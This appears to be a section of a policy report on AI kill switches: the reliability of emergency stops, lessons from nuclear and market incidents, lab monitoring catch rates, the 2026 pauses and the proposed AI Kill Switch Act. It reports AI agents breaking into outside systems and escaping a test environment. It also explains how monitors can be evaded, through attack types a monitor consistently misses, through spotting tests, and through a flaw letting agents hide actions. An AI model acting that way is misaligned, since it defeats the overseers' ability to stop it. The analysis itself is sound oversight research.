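| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |

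These probabilities describe random faults, such as a part wearing out. A programming error, by contrast, is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. For software, the standard therefore prescribes methods of design, review and testing instead of relying on a failure rate. Most AI kill switches consist largely of software, so a low failure rate alone would not qualify them for a level.

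A safety device is idle most of the time, so it can break without anyone noticing. Engineers therefore run proof tests, which operate the device on a schedule to find hidden faults. Suppose such faults arise at a rate of 0.02 a year. The device almost certainly works just after a test, but a year later it has about a 2 per cent chance of being broken. The chance that it is broken therefore averages about 1 per cent with annual tests and about 0.08 per cent with monthly tests.

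That holds only if the test can find every kind of fault. If it misses a tenth of faults, the missed ones accumulate until someone replaces the device. Over ten years, they raise the average risk of failure to about 1.9 per cent with annual tests and 1.1 per cent with monthly ones, so testing twelve times as often removes less than half of the risk.

A test of a laboratory's emergency stop can go out of date much faster than a test of a valve. If engineers test the stop in January and add a new way of launching agents in February, the January result is no evidence that the stop can halt agents launched that way.

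### Why a second switch helps less than expected

Suppose a laboratory has two ways to stop an agent, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if a tenth of each one's failures come from a fault that strikes both, that shared fault alone defeats them once in 1,000 demands. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it limits how much extra switches can help:

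| Arrangement | Failures per million demands, all independent | Failures per million demands, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two switches, either can stop the agent | 100 | 1,081 |
| Three switches, any one can stop the agent | 1 | 1,001 |
| Three switches, two must trigger | 298 | 1,242 |

When switches share faults, adding a third makes almost no difference. The arrangement in the last row, which stops the plant only if two of three switches trigger, is common in industry because it reduces false alarms. When any one of three switches can stop a plant, a fault in any of them can also stop it needlessly. Requiring two prevents most needless stops but makes the plant slightly more likely to keep running when it should stop.

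Nuclear engineers use failure records to estimate the fraction of failures that share a cause. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimations* (Marshall, Rasmuson and Mosleh, 1998), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives such estimates. AI laboratories have no comparable public record, but their emergency stops could also share faults. For example, if engineers must sign in through the same identity service to revoke an agent's login or withdraw its model, one outage would prevent them from doing either.

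### What reactors show about testing

A nuclear reactor's protection system is one of the most thoroughly studied emergency stops. When a reading crosses a set limit, the system cuts the current that holds up the control rods, and in most American reactors the rods then fall into the core and end the chain reaction. The whole system fails too rarely for its failure rate to be measured directly, so the NRC's study of Westinghouse reactors used records of component failures from 1984 to 1995. It combined them in a fault tree, a diagram of which combinations of broken parts would prevent a shutdown. The estimates are on the order of one failure in 100,000 demands, and lower if operators can also trip the reactor by hand. The NRC's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* says the study also aimed to compare its results with the figures in existing risk models.

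A single type of fault can disable both a safety device and its backup, as happened at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. On 25 February 1983, its first reactor received an automatic signal to shut down during start-up. Either of two circuit breakers could have shut it down by cutting the current to the control rods, but neither opened. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. The NRC found that the same type of part had stuck in both breakers, and that poor maintenance had contributed. The manual shutdown worked because it also used a second mechanism inside the breakers, which wasn't connected to the automatic signal. The NRC later required plants to connect the automatic signal to that mechanism too.

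The same automatic trip had also failed three days earlier, but nobody noticed because an operator had pressed the manual trip at almost the same moment and the reactor had shut down. A successful shutdown can therefore hide a failed trip unless someone checks each shutdown method separately. Investigators also could not establish why the attack on Hugging Face wound down, so its end doesn't show that a safeguard worked.

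At Chernobyl, on 26 April 1986, the emergency shutdown system activated, but at first it made the reaction stronger. Operators had withdrawn almost all of the control rods. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging beneath its neutron-absorbing part, with water below the graphite. When an operator pressed the emergency button, the descending graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part of the rods arrived. The rods needed about 18 seconds to insert fully, but the power surged within a few seconds.

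An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 1992 that the power increase caused by the emergency shutdown button may well have been the decisive contribution to the Chernobyl accident. Engineers had measured the same effect in 1983 at Ignalina, another Soviet plant. With more rods already partly inserted, the button would have reduced the power, so a test under ordinary conditions could have passed without showing whether the button was safe to use on the night of the accident. An AI laboratory would make the same mistake if it tested a stop on a few idle agents and then relied on it while thousands were running.

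### What markets show about speed and side effects

Financial exchanges have to stop computer programs that act faster than people can. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes in the "flash crash". At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a heavily traded stock-index future for five seconds, sooner than any committee could have ordered the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered.

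But the pause covered only one contract. Over the next few minutes, hundreds of individual shares and funds traded at absurd prices, some as low as a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Because this is a single case, nobody can be sure how much of the recovery the pause caused.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had no automatic stop of that kind on 1 August 2012. Staff had installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and the eighth began using obsolete code to send orders. Within about 45 minutes the firm had made some four million unintended trades, which cost it more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had set those messages up as alarms. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from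 the seven servers where it worked, which increased the losses.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it had built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million. Staff did not need to understand the fault to stop trading, but they tried to repair the system while it was running.

China's stock market circuit breaker shows that an emergency stop can have harmful side effects even when it works as specified. From 1 January 2016, a 5 per cent move in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. The rule closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the whole session lasted less than half an hour. On both days, prices reached the second limit within minutes of trading resuming after the 15-minute halt. Regulators suspended the rule from 8 January, after only four trading days,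 and acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell before a halt traps them, pushing prices towards the limit. Falling markets elsewhere and worries about China's economy also contributed, and a wider gap between the two limits might have worked better.

### What AI developers have measured

A stop at an AI laboratory works only if detection, decision and execution all succeed. Suppose the chances of success are 0.5 for detection, 0.9 for a decision once the alarm has gone off, and 0.999 for execution once the order has gone out. The chance that all three succeed is

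0.5 × 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.45.

Even with a perfect off switch, the chance of a stop would be 0.45, while raising the chance of detection to 0.9 would increase it to 0.81. These figures count a stop at any time, so the chance of a stop before a deadline is lower.

The detection value of 0.5 has some evidence behind it, but it is slightly generous. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic's monitoring was tested on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. It never caught half of them and caught only eight every time, which puts the average catch rate in a single trial between 23 and 47 per cent. Repeated trials also tended to miss the same attacks. If each trial had independently had a 50 per cent chance of catching an attack, only about one attack in a thousand would have escaped all ten. Running the same monitor again therefore does little to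 catch the attacks it consistently misses.

Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives much higher catch rates, of 91 to 100 per cent on four sets of test cases. Anthropic calls the evaluation an early pilot, and one of the sets consisted of simple attacks. The rates also cover only the first stage of review, in which an AI monitor flags roughly 10,000 items a week. A second model then removes common false alarms, and a researcher reads summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had not evaluated the second model in this way, nor the investigations that follow when staff find something strange. An attack that the first monitor catches can still be missed before anyone decides to stop it.

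A catch rate also applies only where the monitor is running. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, in incidents dating back to April. The models were running without the monitoring Anthropic normally uses for released models. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading agents. That should improve detection, but a monitor that reads records after the agent has acted may raise the alarm too late.

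The 0.9 for decisions is a guess, and the 2025 review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives reasons to doubt it. The review found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often leave unclear who has the final say. It rated their measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". According to Axios, OpenAI aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases, which would remove the human decision.

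Execution should be the easiest step to measure, yet developers have published the least about it. The software company Salesforce sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt one request, one agent or a customer's entire account by blocking credentials. Salesforce claims that the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios's coverage gives no failure rate or number of trials to support the claim.

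No AI developer appears to have published the results of a shutdown drill, with the number of attempts, how long each took and how many failed. No outside audit of a full stop appears to be public either, though California plans to have a switch verified. The closest public evaluations did not test shutdown. METR (2026) spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the company's main claims about risk. The 2026 AI Safety Index gave no developer better than a D+ for work on preventing loss of control, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the grades are averages of expert opinion. Laboratories may run drills privately, but outsiders cannot use unpublished results.

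### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a laboratory did run drills and every one succeeded. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent drills is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 200 emergency-stop drills without a failure, the stop's true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, a laboratory needs about 30,000 drills in a row with no failures. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 drills.

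The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's best results. In one set of tests the monitor caught all 37 attacks, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 8 per cent. In another it caught all five, and there the miss rate could be as high as 45 per cent. (For so few trials the exact formula is needed, because 3/n gives 60 per cent.)

Running 30,000 tests is practical for some emergency stops but not others. A program that created a dummy agent, revoked its login and checked the result once a second could finish in under nine hours. Cutting the power to a data centre 30,000 times, once a day, would take 82 years. Even 100 reactors that each tripped twice a year would need 1,500 years to demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which is why the NRC worked from component failures. A laboratory could likewise test each part of its stop separately and combine the results, but this wouldn't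 reveal shared faults, so it would have to estimate those as well.

Some evidence that an emergency stop is reliable may not apply to new models. Revoking a login may work the same way whichever model is using it, so those test results can carry over, but tests of whether a monitor recognises a model's misbehaviour may have to be repeated. Repeating 30,000 tests for each generation would mean running about 164 a day if a new generation arrived every six months, and 5,000 a day if one arrived every six days.

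### Faults that adapt to the safeguard

All these figures assume that faults occur independently of the safeguard's weaknesses. A person misusing an AI system, or an AI system trying to keep running, might instead wait for a moment when the safeguard is weak. Suppose a stop works in 999 situations out of 1,000. If incidents occur at random, it fails 0.1 per cent of the time, but if the person or AI system causing them can recognise the one situation where it fails and wait for it, the stop fails almost every time. Similarly, a monitor that catches half of all simulated attacks would catch none from an attacker who used only the kinds it misses.

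More tests of the same kind would not correct this, because the rule of 3/n requires future demands to resemble the tests. They also won't resemble the tests if a system can tell when it is being tested. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is about this possibility, which METR thinks could weaken the company's tests for dangerous goals. A shutdown drill would have the same weakness if its success depended on the system's cooperation.

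Adaptation can weaken a safeguard even without hostile intent. Chinese investors who sold ahead of the halt were only trying to protect their savings, but their selling made the circuit breaker less useful. Similarly, an agent that learns to finish tasks before a monitor interrupts them could make the monitor less effective without aiming to avoid oversight.

But many failures will involve no adaptation. An agent stuck in a loop, or one following a badly written instruction, resembles Knight Capital's eighth server, and ordinary reliability figures work well for such failures. Adaptation also affects the three steps differently. Once a machine has lost all power, nothing the system has learned can keep it running there, so a laboratory can measure the reliability of that step much as a factory would. Detection is far more vulnerable to adaptation, because a system can change what the monitor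 sees.

To test detection, the laboratory needs people who study the safeguard and try to defeat it, as METR did. This produces a list of weaknesses instead of a failure rate. If a three-week search finds several, more probably remain, but the list doesn't show how many or how likely anyone is to exploit them.

A laboratory can avoid some of this uncertainty by making an agent's access expire every hour unless a person renews it, as with a renewable chip licence. The agent could still mislead that person, but a missed alarm alone would no longer keep it running. The laboratory could also test the expiry mechanism thousands of times a day.

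## Who can order a stop

If an agent's access expires every hour, somebody must have the authority to refuse to renew it. For now, that person almost always works for the laboratory that runs the agent. Governments are trying to acquire some of that authority, but most of their proposals have not become law.

### Company thresholds

Three leading laboratories have published safety frameworks with a threshold based on how much AI speeds up AI research:

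| Laboratory | Threshold | What crossing it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Tighter security for the model, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
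| Anthropic | Two years of progress in one | Anthropic sets out the risks and safeguards in a report, with no firm promise to pause |

OpenAI's entry dates from April 2025, when *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed AI self-improvement as one of three kinds of capability that the company tracks. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The two signs of Critical self-improvement are the fivefold speed-up in the table and an agent that outperforms human research scientists. Google DeepMind's entry dates from September 2025.

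In an accelerating runaway, OpenAI's speed test could be met too late. In the 200-day example, where capability becomes infinite on day 200, progress reaches twice its starting pace on day 100 and five times on day 160. If the fivefold pace must last two months to count, the test is not met until day 220. A twofold threshold would leave 100 days to respond, provided the laboratory measures its own pace accurately. METR's November estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the pace of a year earlier, is close to twofold, but it uses a different baseline from Anthropic's threshold and covers only easily measured tasks.

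The frameworks are promises that a company can rewrite. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both positions rest on the argument that a laboratory that stops alone gives up influence without making anyone safer, but they also weaken each company's restraint as competition gets closer.

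### The pauses of 2026

Laboratories paused some of their work in 2026 because of security incidents and rising cybersecurity ability. No threshold for the speed of research triggered any of these pauses.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The company first halted research runs in which leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way of running code, then reviewed the other work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reports. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*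 dates that run's restart to 28 August.

Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it paused all training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, the company used teams of agents to attack its own defences and fixed the previously unknown weaknesses they found.

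These pauses were expensive. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" from the security work after July, and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as what it monitors. The pauses are good evidence that a laboratory will stop profitable work for a week or two after a public failure, but nothing that happened in 2026 tested whether one would stop for a year because its research was advancing too fast.

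OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after the restart.

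Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes its new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the breach. The company plans to revise its framework again, so the thresholds in the table may change.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced a bill that would give the US government a say in such decisions. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers companies that run such a system, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

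The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have 90 days after enactment to issue rules for these companies. Each company would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from processing requests, cut off its users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill defines four kinds:

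- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could determine that a covered incident had occurred and order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to comply "as soon as practicable", preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then check by audit or inspection. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that they would have no direct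 access to the company's servers. The order would therefore work only if the company's own switch worked.

A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its issue. Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. A $20 million daily fine would be ruinous for a company that earns $500 million a year from the system, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that earns $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, could pay the fine out of its revenue. However, DHS could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

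The bill does not state how quickly a shutdown must work or how often it may fail, and it requires no drills. DHS might add these requirements by rule, but the shutdown standards it must publish under the bill would be voluntary. The reporting deadline is also long for a fast-moving incident. Suppose DHS learns of an incident only from the company's report, the company takes the full 15 days, and the shutdown follows one day later. In the 200-day example, the company would have to notice the problem by day 184, when capability is 12.5 times its starting level.

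### Why the bill might have missed the breach

The bill would probably not have covered the incident that preceded it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal evaluation.

DHS could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, as testing in a controlled environment, which did not include Hugging Face's production systems. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the agents were still in a structured test. Some exclusion is sensible, because companies would have a reason to test less if they had to report every bad result from a safety test. A narrower exclusion could protect only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

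The bill also covers only companies that offer the system to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this problem, since the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol as one of several models involved, all of which were in internal testing at the time.

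The revenue test could exclude even a released model. If a "covered technology" means one particular model, the developer of a model released in 2026 would not be covered for it until January 2027 at the earliest, because the model earned nothing in 2025. With a new generation every six months, a successor might replace it before then. A court might instead treat a whole product line as one technology, and the bill's wording doesn't settle which reading is right.

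These limits matter a great deal for recursive self-improvement, because a laboratory could use an unreleased model to build the next one without offering either to a customer. The abilities the bill requires mostly concern systems that serve users, and its text never mentions training. An order to "shut down" a model might stop that model's research work, but a partly trained successor would be a covered technology only if its development had already used enough computing power.

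DHS could fix part of this itself. The bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technologies within 90 days and every year after that. It must consider, among other things, the need to cover organisations whose work could advance AI capabilities relevant to national security, which might let it include unreleased models. But the bill does not let DHS change the definition of a covered incident, so only Congress could change the exclusion for testing.

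At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Other powers to stop or slow AI

A separate proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, met similar difficulty in the other chamber, where opponents blocked it on 16 September. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas to enact. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump has opposed measures that could hold the industry back. The accord that he and six technology executives signed in September is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors.

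The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require the largest developers to publish information about their systems, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, was rewriting it in November. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. The added requirements could give officials the measurements they would need to order a stop, but would not stop anything themselves.

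Some proposals would take effect before any incident. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently. Another proposal is a pause above 10²⁵ operations. On H100 chips running at full speed, at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, that computation would cost about $7 million, so the pause would apply to much smaller developers than a $100 million threshold would. Both kinds of threshold go out of date as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, a system that costs $100 million to develop today would cost about $11 million in two years at the same cloud prices.

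California issued an executive order on 18 September and plans to have a kill switch verified. A governor's executive order can take effect without a vote in the legislature, but it mainly directs state agencies, so it is a weaker basis than a statute for forcing a private company to shut something down.

The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. This duty does not cover the systems that matter most here, and a 2026 amendment postponed it until December 2027 at the earliest. For general-purpose models, which include the leading language models, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and can fine one that refuses. These powers apply to products on the market. The Act largely exempts research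 and testing before release, which is the same gap that the American bill leaves.

### What American officials could do today

Without a new law, US officials would have to rely on powers that Congress created for other purposes. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity quickly. A court could order a data-centre operator to shut down, but getting the order would take time. The paper describes the legal powers for forcing a network disconnection as "ill-suited, untested, or both".

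The best-known emergency power over the electricity system is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. *The President and the Power Grid* explains that it lets the Energy Department order the temporary connection of power plants or transmission equipment in a war or emergency. The department has used it to keep a Michigan power plant running that regulators had judged unnecessary, and courts are now considering the cost of doing so. Because the section covers connecting equipment, a lawyer would have to stretch it a long way to justify disconnecting a customer.

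Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. They give the example of a mid-sized firm whose agent goes rogue. The firm would probably earn too little to be covered by the AI Kill Switch Act. The developer that licensed the model to the firm would be covered for its own services but could not stop the firm's agent, so the agent would keep running even if DHS issued the developer a lawful order.

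### The case for and against a government switch

Rep. Ted Lieu argues that AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs clear authority to shut down a system its owner has lost control of. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports an interview in which he said that advanced models were already breaking into other companies' systems without authorisation. Supporters quoted by his office add that no law currently guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their systems. One supporter also argues that customers will trust agents with more important work if somebody can stop them.

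Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* sets out the opposing case, mainly through Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank. He doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to end a cyber intrusion. The July attack supports his view, since it was over before anyone at OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But the bill would also require companies to have a working switch in advance, which they could use without waiting for an order.

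Thierer also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do what the law requires and then stop competing to do better. A law that requires a switch but doesn't require testing it could have this effect. That baseline would still be better than no switch, and developers have apparently not published any shutdown drills, which suggests they weren't competing on this anyway.

His most serious worry is that a government able to switch off a widely used source of information could use that power against speech it dislikes, which would raise First Amendment questions. According to Reason, an "internet kill switch" proposed in 2010 failed partly for this reason, and partly because central control would have created a single point of failure. The bill offers some protection, since an order must be proportionate, DHS must report it to Congress, and a court can review it. But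 the order takes effect before any review, and the bill defines loss of control broadly. Models sometimes pursue unintended goals in ordinary ways, so an official looking for an excuse to order a stop could probably find one.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The bill names a decision-maker but is much less clear about what has to stop, because one model may run under several product names, inside other companies' software and in the laboratory's own research. A law could reduce the risk of abuse by making every order expire after, say, seven days unless a court extended it. That would still allow a fast stop, but the government would have to go to court to extend the order, instead of the company having to go to court to end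 it.

Thierer's remaining objection is that American law does not bind Chinese developers, so a shutdown power could put American companies at a disadvantage while the danger continued elsewhere. Whether he is right depends on how much laboratories learn from one another.

### Why one laboratory's stop may not be enough

In Burtsev's model, laboratories whose improvements spread through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs can amplify their gains together even if none would do so alone. Suppose five equal laboratories each have an internal R of 0.5, and an improvement at any of them also produces 0.2 of an improvement at each of the others. If all five are slightly ahead of their expected path, each gets 0.5 from its own lead and 0.2 from each of its four competitors:

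R = 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.3.

If one laboratory stops completely, each of the others has only three competitors to learn from, and R falls to 1.1. If two stop, it falls to 0.9.

| Laboratories still working | Joint R | Shortest time for a lead to double, with a six-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 16 months |
| 4 | 1.1 | 44 months |
| 3 | 0.9 | Leads fade |

One laboratory's stop therefore almost triples the shortest possible doubling time, but it doesn't end the amplification. The effect lasts only as long as the stop, after which R returns to 1.3. An 11-day pause takes up about 6 per cent of a six-month development cycle.

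These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If one laboratory had an R of 1.05 on its own, the joint R could not fall below 1.05 while that laboratory kept working, even if the other four stopped. Stopping some laboratories could also strengthen the others. If researchers from the two that stopped joined the other three and raised each one's internal R from 0.5 to 0.6, the joint R would be 1.0 instead of 0.9.

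Laboratories could also reduce R by sharing less. With all five working, cutting each transfer from 0.2 to 0.12 gives a joint R of 0.98. But sharing less could also restrict safety research and warnings about incidents, which travel through the same channels.

Burtsev's model partly answers the objection about China. In one of its scenarios, rival national blocs each have an R below 1, but transfers between them raise the combined R to about 1.15. A bloc that stopped would fall behind, as Thierer fears, but its rival would lose a source of improvements and might no longer amplify its own gains. The size of this effect depends on how much the rival relies on foreign research, which nobody has measured in these terms.

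Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS could direct a shutdown order only to the company responsible for a covered incident. If one of the five laboratories lost control of an agent, the other four could continue, even if they used the same methods.

### Slowing down together

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators who work inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment.

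Evaluators make it more likely that someone outside the company will notice a problem and be able to confirm whether a promised stop has happened, but they don't lower R. Only the second and third steps would change the loop's speed or strength, and neither company had promised to take them alone.

Pacing, like a compute cap, would slow the five laboratories in the example but leave their joint R at 1.3. If two of them stopped instead and the other three worked at full speed, progress would remain fast, but small gains would fade. An agreement on pace would therefore mainly gain time, which its members would need to use to improve their safeguards.

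Any such agreement faces several objections. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety concerns. Individual delays help when the danger comes from a single product, but they do little about a self-improvement loop that runs through several companies, because each company would have to act on an effect it can't see in its own results. Competitors who agree to limit their output may also break antitrust law unless a government approves the arrangement. Finally, a company that secretly continued would gain most when the others complied.

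Public opinion gives politicians some reason to help. In an AP-NORC poll from September, 64 per cent of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast. In December, the campaign group Irreplaceable began calling for a halt to all work on the most advanced AI, to give Congress time to write good laws. A halt with no agreed end would be much harder to maintain than a slowdown, because each laboratory's losses would grow every month.

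A smaller agreement, between two laboratories, might be easier to reach. Anthropic's policy makes a pause depend on having a lead, and OpenAI's allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor does. If every laboratory waits for the others, none will stop. Two laboratories could each promise to stop if the other did, so that neither risked stopping alone. In the five-laboratory example, two laboratories stopping would be enough to bring the joint R down to 0.9. Each would need proof that the other had stopped, which could come from the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit.
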